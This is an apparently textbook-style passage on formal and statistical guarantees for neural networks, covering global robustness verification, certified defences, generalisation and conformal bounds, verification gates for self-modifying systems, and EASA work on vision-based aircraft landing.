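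A small example shows what these checks can miss. Suppose a substance melts at 3 degrees, and a network has to classify samples as solid or liquid from their temperature x. The solid training samples were all at −4 degrees or below, and the liquid ones were all at 4 degrees or above. The network gives "liquid" a score of x and "solid" a score of 0, and it outputs the class with the higher score, so its boundary is at 0 degrees, halfway between the two groups. It is right about every training sample but wrong about every sample between 0 and 3 degrees.

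### Stability wherever the network is confident

Katz and colleagues avoided the overly strict demand for a constant answer around every input by limiting changes in confidence instead. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require a constant answer only where the network is confident. Classifiers usually turn their scores z₁ to zₙ into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

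share of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The largest share is the network's confidence. At 2 degrees, the example network has a confidence of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, in "liquid". With a confidence threshold κ, the property is that for every x and x′ in the domain,

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

This property compares two runs of the network, because neither x nor x′ is a known reference point, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Athavale and colleagues therefore treat two copies of the network, each with its own input, as one network of twice the size. An ordinary verifier can then search for a pair that breaks the rule.

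They used Marabou, which, like Reluplex, builds on the simplex method and needs functions made of straight pieces. Softmax is curved, so they approximated it with straight segments. The approximation is very close for two classes, but it can be off by about 0.17 for three classes, and the error grows with the number of classes. To certify a three-class network at a threshold of 0.9, they would have to prove the property at about 0.73.

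Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on records about people. For a network that predicted whether a bank customer was a good credit risk, the verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7. A 45-second search for the lowest threshold with a proof ended at 0.75. They also used the method to check fairness, by letting the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute. A network that predicted reoffending gave different answers for two otherwise similar people of different ethnicity, with a confidence of 0.969 in one of the answers. Proving that this never happens above 0.999 took nearly three hours.

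The credit result may be weaker than it looks, because Athavale and colleagues report that it holds for all input distances. If ε is so large that any two customers count as close, a single answer with more than 75% confidence would require the network to put every customer in the same class. The counterexamples show that the network uses both classes, so it could then never be more than 75% confident about anyone, and the property would hold only because it never applies. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a network with low confidence can pass this way.

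### Following the difference between two runs

According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), earlier verifiers of this property handled at most tens of neurons. Their tool, TwoSafe, published in June 2026, handles up to 500.

TwoSafe describes each neuron's possible values with a zonotope, which is a fixed centre plus several terms, each a coefficient times an unknown between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share unknowns, which preserves some of the relationship between their values. A ReLU that might be active or inactive adds a new unknown for the approximation error.

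With two copies of a network, these errors add up. Two copies given the same input always produce equal outputs. But in one of the paper's examples, with just two ReLUs, separate zonotopes for the two copies allow the outputs to differ by up to 1, because each copy has its own error term. TwoSafe adds a third zonotope that tracks the difference between their values from layer to layer, and in this example it gives a difference of exactly 0.

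For global robustness, the two inputs may differ by up to ε. If an input ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, TwoSafe writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c are unknowns between −1 and 1. The difference is 0.05(b − c), which is never more than 0.1 in size, and every pair of values that close together fits some choice of a, b and c. If the resulting bounds are too loose to settle the question, TwoSafe halves the range of one unknown and tries each half separately.

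TwoSafe can also check a weaker property, which requires nearby inputs to get the same class only if both answers are confident. The example network outputs "liquid" with a confidence of 0.77 at 1.2 degrees and "solid" with a confidence of 0.57 at −0.3 degrees. With a confidence threshold of 0.75 and an ε of 1.5, this pair violates the 2024 property but not the weaker one. The network satisfies the weaker property because its confident "liquid" answers begin at 1.1 degrees and its confident "solid" answers at −1.1, which are more than 1.5 degrees apart. The weaker property is enough if the system rejects answers below the threshold or passes them to a person.

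The table gives some of the results, with a time limit of two hours. The last two columns show whether the property requires one or both answers to be confident.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Threshold | One confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved in 58 seconds |
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved in 0.7 seconds | Proved in 38 seconds |
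| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved in 1.9 hours |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 3 minutes | Proved in 2.4 minutes |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 seconds | Proved in 11 seconds |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | False |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved in 11 seconds |

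The activity network uses 561 sensor measurements, each between −1 and 1, to tell whether a person is walking, standing or doing something else. The proof covers all combinations of these measurements, so nobody has to run the verifier again for a new reading within those limits. If the network's confidence in a new reading is above 0.9, changing every measurement by up to 0.01 cannot produce a different answer with a confidence above 0.9.

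The aircraft result covers much less, because the proof applies only to narrow ranges of distance and the two speeds. TwoSafe also found no input in that region with confidence above the threshold, though it checked only briefly, so this proof may be empty too. It did find confident inputs for the other networks.

A network with 500 ReLUs is small compared with those in the annual verification competition. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that global robustness verifiers don't handle networks as large as those local verifiers handle. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (August 2026) addresses global robustness over a box of inputs.

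A high-confidence answer can also be wrong. At 2 degrees, the example network outputs "liquid" with confidence 0.88, well above the threshold of 0.75, and satisfies the weaker property, but the sample is solid.

### Certificates from a limit on steepness

Running a local verifier on every new input can take minutes per picture. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) reduced the extra computation for certification to almost nothing by limiting how steeply a network's scores can change. A Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for class i guarantees that moving the input by a distance r changes that class's score by at most Kᵢr. One way to find such a constant is to take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiply these factors together. This constant holds over the whole input space, so it needs to be calculated only once, after training.

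Suppose that class j has the highest score for a new input. Within a distance ε, its score can fall by at most Kⱼε, while the score zᵢ of another class can rise by at most Kᵢε. Leino and colleagues therefore give the network an extra output, "cannot certify", whose score is the largest value of

zᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

over all the other classes i. If this is the highest score, the network abstains. For example, suppose there are two classes with scores of 5 and 3, and both constants are 2. With an ε of 0.3, the extra score is 3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, so the network returns the first class with a certificate. With an ε of 0.6, the extra score is 5.4 and the network abstains.

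The abstentions also give the network a form of global robustness. Any two inputs that it assigns to different classes are more than 2ε apart, because it abstains in a strip between them. A confidence threshold similarly excludes inputs near a boundary.

Ordinary networks are too steep for this to work. For one CIFAR-10 network, the upper limit on the Lipschitz constant was about 12 million, so it would abstain on almost every input. Leino and colleagues trained their networks with the extra output in place. Because "cannot certify" is never the right label, this training penalises unnecessary steepness, and it lowered the limit to 15.8. They also proved that using one constant for the whole space need not reduce the number of certificates. If a network's steepness near each point in some finite set is low enough to certify those points, another network exists that can certify them all with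 a single constant, though training may not find it.

Their CIFAR-10 network was right on 77.0% of the test photographs, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. On 58.4% of the photographs, it was right and its prediction was certified not to change within a Euclidean distance of 36/255, about 0.14. Certifying all 10,000 photographs took 0.4 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for an earlier method.

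A system under attack normally receives only the altered input, but the certificate is still useful. If it covers every input within ε of the altered one, and the original is that close, the network would have given the original the same class, so the attacker hasn't changed the answer.

### Certificates from random noise

The Lipschitz method requires special training and a usable limit for every layer. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, works with any classifier, however large. Niazi and colleagues later adapted this standard method to pictures of faces.

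The smoothed classifier returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let p₁ be the probability of that class and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability p.

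For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If f labelled 99% of the copies "cat", the radius would be 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with these percentages. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. With two classes, the move does the most damage if f's boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction of movement. Even then, a move of length r reduces the share of "cat" answers only to

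Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve stays below z. In the example, a move of 0.4 reduces the share from 90% to about 68%, which is still a majority. The share falls to 50% only when the move reaches 0.64. Ford and colleagues used the same flat-boundary calculation to estimate how far ordinary networks are from an error. Here it gives a guarantee, because no other boundary can be worse for the smoothed classifier. The guarantee doesn't apply to f itself, which an attacker may still be able to fool.

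For a neural network, nobody can calculate p₁ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 receive the same class, the lower bound on p₁ is only 0.99993. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example, although the true radius might be infinite.

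The method worked on ImageNet with a standard large network. At a radius of 0.5, 49% of the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified, and at a radius of 3, 12% were. A Euclidean distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by about 3% of their range. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A prediction from only 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

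### What a certificate on arrival settles

A system that certifies each input on arrival doesn't need the list of reference points that Goodfellow and Papernot thought nobody could write. Any new input can receive a certificate of stability.

The system may still fail to certify a particular input, and its designer doesn't know in advance how often that will happen. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could also alter a picture so that only slightly over half of its noisy copies keep their original class, which often forces the smoothed classifier to abstain. A spam filter could then hold back the message, but a self-driving car in traffic still has to act.

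Both methods also leave open whether the certified answer is correct. In the melting example, "liquid" leads by 2 points at 2 degrees, and the lead changes by 1 point per degree, so the Lipschitz method certifies the answer for any ε below 2. Smoothing with a σ of 1 gives almost the same result. About 97.7% of the noisy copies stay above 0 degrees, so the radius is 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.977), or about 2. Both certificates are valid, and they guarantee the answer "liquid" between 0 and 4 degrees. But the substance is solid up to 3 degrees, so the true label changes inside the certified region, as it did with the handmade digits.

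### Agreement between separately trained networks

Stability is weak evidence that a prediction is right. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) use agreement between networks as evidence instead. They train several networks on the same task with different random seeds. Their hypothesis, based on the opening of *Anna Karenina*, is that good networks resemble one another, while bad networks are bad in different ways. If so, networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs are more likely to be right.

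For two networks N₁ and N₂ and a domain D of possible inputs, they measure the largest disagreement anywhere in the domain:

the maximum of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over all x in D.

This check also uses two runs, but now of two different networks on the same input. Amir and colleagues join the networks at the input and use Marabou to check whether any x in the domain makes the outputs differ by at least a given amount. They then narrow down the maximum difference by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If the outputs can't differ by more than 16, the first check is whether they ever differ by at least 8. If they don't, the next check is for 4, and if they do differ by at least 4, the one after that is for 6.

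Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The procedure removes the quarter of networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar or a set number of rounds has passed.

Amir and colleagues tried the procedure on four tasks. Three involve control: balancing a pole on a moving cart, driving a car out of a valley, and setting how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In the fourth, a network receives ten numbers and must add the first two. All the networks did well under their training conditions, but many failed under new ones. The last column of the table gives the probability that a random selection of the same size would have contained no failing network.

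| Task | New conditions | Networks | Failing networks | Selected | Failing among selected | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Platform about four times as long | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Car in a valley | More distant start and higher target | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
| Internet traffic | Initial rate up to 8 times the link's capacity, not 1.5 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6% |
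| Addition | Numbers up to 1,000 in size, not 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8% |

Chance alone would produce all four results only about once in 60,000 attempts, so agreement does help predict which networks will do well on new inputs. The addition task was easier than it might have been, because Amir and colleagues chose the five best and five worst of 50 networks and left out the 40 in between.

The method required about 84,000 verifier queries across these tasks, and some queries took hours. Amir and colleagues also tried searching for disagreements with less computation, using adversarial attacks or 1,000 random inputs, but these searches sometimes underestimated the maximum disagreement, and the procedure then kept some failing networks.

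If the verifier finds an input on which two networks differ by 10, at least one of them is wrong by 5 or more, because the true answer can't be less than 5 away from both. This proves that an error exists without anyone having to know the true answer. Agreement doesn't prove that the networks are right, since both could be wrong by the same amount. Amir and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct or that they generalise. The method also assumes that a task has only one good solution, so two networks that balance the pole equally well in different ways would count as disagreeing.

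Networks that learn from the same examples can easily share an error. Suppose an engineer trains three networks on the melting data and their boundaries fall at −0.5, 0 and 0.4 degrees. Their disagreement about a sample at 0.2 degrees correctly signals a problem. But at 2 degrees, all three wrongly output "liquid". More networks would probably make the same error, because the training data contain nothing between −4 and 4 degrees. A single labelled sample at 2 degrees would expose the error.

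## Bounding the error rate on new inputs

A large random sample of labelled inputs can bound how often a network errs on inputs nobody has collected, but it doesn't show which of those inputs the network gets wrong.

### Error rates from a fresh test set

Suppose a network is wrong with probability p on inputs from the distribution it will be used on. The probability that n independent tests on such inputs show no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this probability is about e⁻³, or 5%, and when p is higher, it is even smaller. An engineer who sees no errors in n tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. The 95% describes the testing method, which would wrongly pass a network with a higher error rate less than once in 20 attempts.

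If a model makes no errors in n trials, its error rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand trials without an error therefore support an error rate of at most 0.03%. For a target of one error in a billion, a figure familiar from aviation, the engineer needs about three billion error-free trials, each with a reliable label. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the error rate. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 in the bound becomes 6.9, so the engineer needs only 2.3 times as many trials.

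In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) quotes a rule that also covers tests with some errors. The upper limit is the highest error rate at which the test would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors.

| Errors in 10,000 trials | Measured error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
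| 100 | 1.00% | 1.18% |

If a verifier proves a network stable around each of 10,000 random inputs, then, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of new inputs are unstable. This limit doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of pixels, and the same rule works for any property that someone can check one input at a time.

The test inputs must play no part in training, because a network can do much better on its training inputs than on new ones, as the robust generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 shows. If an engineer tests M networks on the same inputs and keeps one that made no errors, its result may be due to luck, so the limit on its error rate rises from ln(1/0.05)/n to ln(M/0.05)/n. With 1,000 networks and 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1%. It does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker.

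### Bounds from the training data

Training also chooses between networks, but from a vastly larger set. A uniform convergence bound allows for every network that training could have produced. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, start from a simple version. If there are M possible networks and m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network's generalisation gap is at most

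√(ln(M/δ)/(2m)).

The digit classifier that DLV checked has about 600,000 parameters. If each one takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 19.2 million possible networks, and ln M is about 13.3 million. With MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, the bound on the gap is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), bounds based on the VC dimension are often vacuous for modern networks too, largely because the networks have so many parameters.

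PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with a quantity that can be much smaller. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a distribution P over networks, called the prior. Training then produces a second distribution Q, for example the trained weights plus random noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap of networks drawn from Q is at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)),

where KL again measures how easily one can tell samples of Q from samples of P. If a network still works when its weights vary a lot, Q can be wide and therefore closer to P. For a gap of at most 10 points on MNIST, KL has to be below about 1,200, compared with the 13.3 million above.

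Walker and Lomuscio credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with proving the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for neural networks in 2017. One of their networks separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with a test error of about 3%, and they proved that its error rate was at most about 16%. Wenda Zhou and colleagues later proved a bound for an ImageNet network, based on how far the network can be compressed. Their bound on the error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

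Bounds for language models are at a similar stage. These models assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their loss, an average in bits per token, is higher when they assign lower probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by its tens of thousands of active internal features instead of its parameters.

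| Model | Measured loss | Proved limit | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

A loss of b bits is like choosing among 2ᵇ equally likely tokens. GPT-2's measured loss corresponds to about 165 tokens, and the proved upper limit on its loss to about 29,000, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. These limits used 200,000 calibration examples. With 32,000, GPT-2's limit rose to 20.11 bits, worse than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seeks such limits for models trained on tasks with checkable answers.

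Stability bounds, a third approach, are based on how much a single training example affects the trained network's loss. Stability here refers to the training procedure, not to the network's output around an input. Suppose that replacing one training example never changes the trained network's loss on any input by more than ε. If we swap a training example with a new input and train again, the new input becomes a training example and the old one becomes unseen. Since both came from the same distribution, the expected generalisation gap, which is the difference between the expected loss on a new input and on a training example, is at most ε.

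The hard part is finding ε. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report that calculating it by formula gives vacuous bounds even for small networks. If an engineer can hold some data back, a fresh test set usually gives a much tighter limit than any of these bounds. Vovk notes that several researchers have found this limit surprisingly hard to improve on.

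### Coverage on average

Conformal prediction gives each new input a set of possible answers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the most common version of the method, the doctor trains a model on some of the past patients, tests it on the rest, and records how far off each prediction was. With 99 of these held-out patients, the doctor takes the 95th smallest error, say 5 units. The interval for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 5 units.

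The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, because all the patients come from the same distribution. The interval contains the true value if that rank is 95 or lower, so it has at least a 95% chance of containing it. This bound holds for any model and any distribution.

However, the guarantee is an average over patients. If one patient in 20 is under 25, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and coverage would still be 95%.

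Vovk found a milder version of this problem in a spam filter that returned sets of labels. Its target error rate was 5%, and over eight runs the sets missed the true label for 5.75% of test messages on average. They missed it for 9.06% of the spam but only 3.64% of the legitimate email. Calibrating the two classes separately brought the rates to 5.15% and 5.10%.

### Coverage at each input

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Vovk proved, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), that a method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can offer such a guarantee only if its answers are nearly useless.

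The melting example shows why. Suppose that a method receives 10,000 labelled samples and returns a set of labels for any temperature. At each temperature, the set must contain the true label with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution. Consider two possible worlds:

- In world A, the substance is liquid at every temperature near 20 degrees.
- World B is the same, except that the substance is solid in a very narrow band around 20 degrees. The band contains only one sample in ten million.

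The chance that any of the 10,000 training samples falls in the band is at most 0.1%. Otherwise, the training data are the same in both worlds. In world B, the method must include "solid" at 20 degrees at least 95% of the time. It must therefore also include "solid" at least 94.9% of the time in world A, where this is wrong. Narrowing the band can bring this figure arbitrarily close to 95%.

The same argument applies to every label, so with ten digits the set must contain at least 9.5 labels on average. If the answer can be any number, the interval must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time, because world B can place the true value arbitrarily far away. A method can meet the requirement without using the data by returning every possible answer 95% of the time and no answer otherwise.

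The theorem doesn't cover inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly, since a method can learn about them from repeated examples. Strictly speaking, these include digital pictures, because there are only finitely many. But the argument still works for a picture with a tiny probability q. World B differs only in that picture's label, and the method must include any given label with a probability of at least 95% minus 10,000q. For almost any photograph, q is so small that this is practically 95%.

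A finite sample can't rule out an unexpected error on an input it doesn't contain, because the true label there is unknown, even though the network's output can be computed. This limit is the closest formal counterpart to the barrier Goodfellow and Papernot described in 2017.

An assumption about the world can remove the obstacle. If the substance melts at a single temperature, a solid sample at −4 degrees and a liquid one at 4 determine every label outside that interval, and world B is impossible. The proof for the road camera likewise relied on a model of how positions produce pictures. Vovk also points out that there are useful methods with coverage at each input under a standard linear model.

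### Coverage for groups

A less demanding goal is 95% coverage in every group that includes at least a tenth of patients. A simple way to achieve it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in a single group that contains a tenth of patients, 0.5% of all patients is only 5% of that group. But the intervals may be much wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the groups can be any set of patients. A patient's exact measurements may determine the outcome, so a finite sample can't rule out that some group contains almost all the patients for whom the intervals are wrong.

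Useful guarantees are possible if someone restricts the groups in advance, for example to a list of age bands. Barber and colleagues also consider groups of all inputs within some distance of a point. For pictures with 784 pixels, they show that a slightly stronger version of the guarantee is no better than the simple solution with 391 or fewer examples. With far more examples, the stronger version can be useful, but each group must still contain a tenth of all pictures, far more than the neighbourhoods that verifiers check contain.

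*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes other attempts to improve coverage for specific inputs by relaxing the strict requirement. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several options, including separate guarantees for each group or label. Another option is to assign each input a weight and require the weighted average coverage to be correct. All of these options still average over many inputs.

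### Adding verified regions to a test

A proof of correctness over a region tells the engineer where errors can't be, so it should tighten a statistical limit. Walker and Lomuscio propose a way to do this. Suppose that a network is provably correct throughout a region that contains a share p of the inputs by probability. An engineer tests it on m random inputs. The true error rate is then at most the measured error rate plus a margin of approximately

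√(ln(1/δ)/(2m(1 + p))),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Without a verified region, p is 0, and the margin is the one for a single network (M = 1).

Suppose that the network makes 5 errors in 100 tests and the engineer wants 95% confidence.

| Method | Share of inputs verified | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple margin | 0% | 17.2% |
| Walker and Lomuscio's margin | 50% | 15.0% |
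| Walker and Lomuscio's margin | 90% | 13.9% |
| Exact test-set rule | 0% | 10.2% |

The exact rule gives the lowest limit here without any verification, because the simple margin is loose when errors are rare. Walker and Lomuscio say that halving the simple margin would take 4,300% more test inputs, but 300% more would be enough, since the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. They also estimate, using a separate formula, that verifying 21% of the inputs would halve the bound, but the formula above gives a reduction of only about 9%.

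The proof also contains an error that can make the theorem false. For a test input in the verified region, it treats the difference between the true error rate R and the network's loss as 0. The loss there is 0, so the difference is actually R. For example, if a network is right on a region with half of all inputs and wrong everywhere else, R is 50%. For 10,000 tests and a δ of one in a billion, the formula gives a margin of 2.6 points. The probability that the measured error rate falls more than 2.6 points below 50% is about 75 in a billion, which is more than δ. At 95% confidence, the formula's margin is wide enough for the theorem to hold in this example.

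A simpler combination avoids the problem. All errors are outside the verified region, so the overall error rate is (1 − p) times the error rate outside it. Suppose the region contains 90% of the inputs, and the network makes no errors on 10,000 random inputs from outside it. The error rate outside is then at most 0.03%, and the overall rate is at most a tenth of that, 0.003%.

To find those 10,000 inputs, the engineer has to draw about 100,000. An ordinary test in which the network was right on all 100,000 would also give a limit of 0.003%. The proof therefore saves labelling and testing 90,000 inputs, but not collecting them. The engineer also has to estimate p from a sample. Walker and Lomuscio suggest using a separate set of inputs for this.

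The benefit depends on what share of real inputs the verified region contains. If none of MNIST's 10,000 test pictures falls in the neighbourhoods around the training pictures, then with 95% confidence those neighbourhoods contain at most about 0.03% of digits. Verifying them would hardly change any bound. A region described by a model of the world can contain far more, but a proof about it must show that the predictions are correct, not just stable.

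### Verifying the training procedure

Verification can also help with the stability bounds, which need a limit on how much one training example matters. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker get this limit from Abstract Gradient Training, a method that keeps an interval for every weight during training. After each step, the intervals contain every value the weights could have if someone had replaced up to k of the n training examples with anything.

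For example, suppose each of 500 examples can pull a weight by between −0.1 and 0.1 in each step, and training changes the weight by 0.05 times the average pull. Replacing one example can change the average by at most 0.2/500, or 0.0004, and the weight by at most 0.00002 in the first step. In the next step, the altered weight can affect the pulls of the other 499 examples, so the interval of possible weights may grow faster.

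At the end of training, the method runs a separate validation set through the network with each weight represented as an interval. This gives the lowest and highest possible loss for each input. The average width of these ranges, plus an allowance for sampling error, is an upper bound on how much the replacements can change the average loss.

That limit applies only near the training set at hand, and other training sets from the same distribution might be less stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore calculate a limit Uₖ on the effect of one further replacement, for all training sets that differ from the actual one in up to k examples. More distant sets count for less. With probability at least 1 − δ, apart from the allowance for sampling error, the expected gap is at most

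(the largest value of Uₖe^(−βk)) × exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

Changing one training example can change the ideal version of the discounted maximum by at most a factor of e^β, so a random training set is unlikely to give a value far below the average. The second factor allows for how far below the average the value might fall. If β is 1/√n, this factor is about 3.9 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of examples.

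The experiments used small networks that sorted inputs into two classes. One separated odd from even MNIST digits, and another separated animals from vehicles using features from a larger network trained on ImageNet. A third, trained on 500 examples, identified hate speech from the internal representations of language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. The method verified only the training of the small network added on top of the language model.

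Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier sound methods. Calculating them for 100 values of k took between 2 and 3.5 seconds for networks trained on 500 examples for 100 steps. The bounds were looser for deeper networks because the intervals widen from layer to layer, and longer training can also make the bounds vacuous. An older method that estimates stability numerically often gave values below the true gap, so its results were not reliable bounds.

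The main theorem concerns the expected gap, which is an average over all the training sets the distribution could produce. The network an engineer has trained may have a larger gap. An appendix gives a bound for that network, but it is much looser. With 500 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 56 times the largest change in loss that different training data could cause on any one input, plus about 5% of the full range of losses. This bound is informative only if different training data could never change the loss on any input by more than about 1.7% of that range, and a training procedure that depends so little on its data would hardly learn anything.

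A small gap also doesn't imply a low error rate, because a network can do equally badly on old and new inputs. An engineer can check the error rate more directly by counting the trained network's errors on the labelled validation inputs. The network wasn't trained on those inputs, so the test-set rule applies to that particular network.

### Listed scenarios and sampled ones

Formal proofs and statistical tests each apply only within some domain. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that these restrictions are more alike than they seem. The paper considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each change.

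The gate can be a trained classifier, with a statistical guarantee for the distribution of proposals it learned from. It can also be a verifier that starts from a version known to be safe in a list of scenarios. Suppose this version stays at least a distance m from any obstacle, and changing the parameters by a distance r shifts the system's path by at most Lr. The verifier accepts a new version only if r is below m/L, so no accepted version will hit an obstacle in any listed scenario. If the obstacles change, neither gate's guarantee still holds.

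The comparison is right that neither gate has a guarantee outside its domain, but the domains cover different unseen cases. A random sample of scenarios supports a claim about new scenarios from the same distribution, on average. The verifier's proof is certain for every version it accepts, but only in the listed scenarios. It gives no guarantee for a new scenario, even an ordinary one. The list therefore has the same limitation as a list of reference points. A proof over a continuous range of scenarios would avoid this, as the one for the road camera did, but it requires a formal description of the range.

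Scrivens also proves that a classifier with no chance of accepting an unsafe proposal has no chance of accepting a safe one either, and concludes that safety gates should use verification. The theorem assumes that any set with some probability of containing a safe proposal also has some probability of containing an unsafe one. The verified ball violates this assumption because it can contain safe proposals but no unsafe ones. A classifier that receives each proposal's distance from the known safe version could accept exactly the proposals in the ball. The theorem therefore applies only to classifiers whose inputs leave out the information the verifier uses.

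The verifier's guarantee for a language model also depends on an estimate of L. Scrivens applied the method to 147,456 adjustable parameters of GPT-2 and counted a version as safe if a standard measure of its prediction error on a fixed text stayed below twice the original value. To estimate L, Scrivens measured the effect of changes in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. In this many dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1/384 of the steepest slope (1/√147,456), so the estimate could be much too low. The estimate would have allowed a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The smaller radius leaves more room for error but doesn't make the guarantee a proof, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the estimate being high enough. All 50 random versions tested inside the ball were safe, which by the test-set rule supports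 a failure rate of at most about 6% for versions drawn in the same way.

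## Vision systems for landing aircraft

A camera on an aircraft approaching a runway can record far more pictures than anyone could list, and no formula generates them all, unlike in the three-line road example. An aviation regulator therefore has to decide what other evidence to accept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied this question in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. The first project's 2020 report used a system that guides aircraft to a runway as its example. EASA described the report as a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its term for evidence that a trained model will behave as intended, including on new inputs.

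*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) continued the work with a system that spots other aircraft. The report first came out in 2021, and the 2024 edition adds an appendix on graphics processors. Daedalean also applied the method to its landing system in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) summarises both EASA projects and describes the landing system in detail.

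### The landing system and its conditions of use

The system uses a forward-looking camera and two neural networks. The first network finds the runway in the full picture. The second takes a crop around the runway and estimates six numbers that describe its shape there, such as the position of the point where its edges would meet if extended. An explicit formula converts these numbers and the runway's width, taken from a database, into the aircraft's position and orientation. Conventional software then smooths the results over time.

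Engineers call the stated conditions of use the operational design domain. For the landing system, they include the following limits.

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (about 0.6 to 3.7 km) |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Less than 5° |
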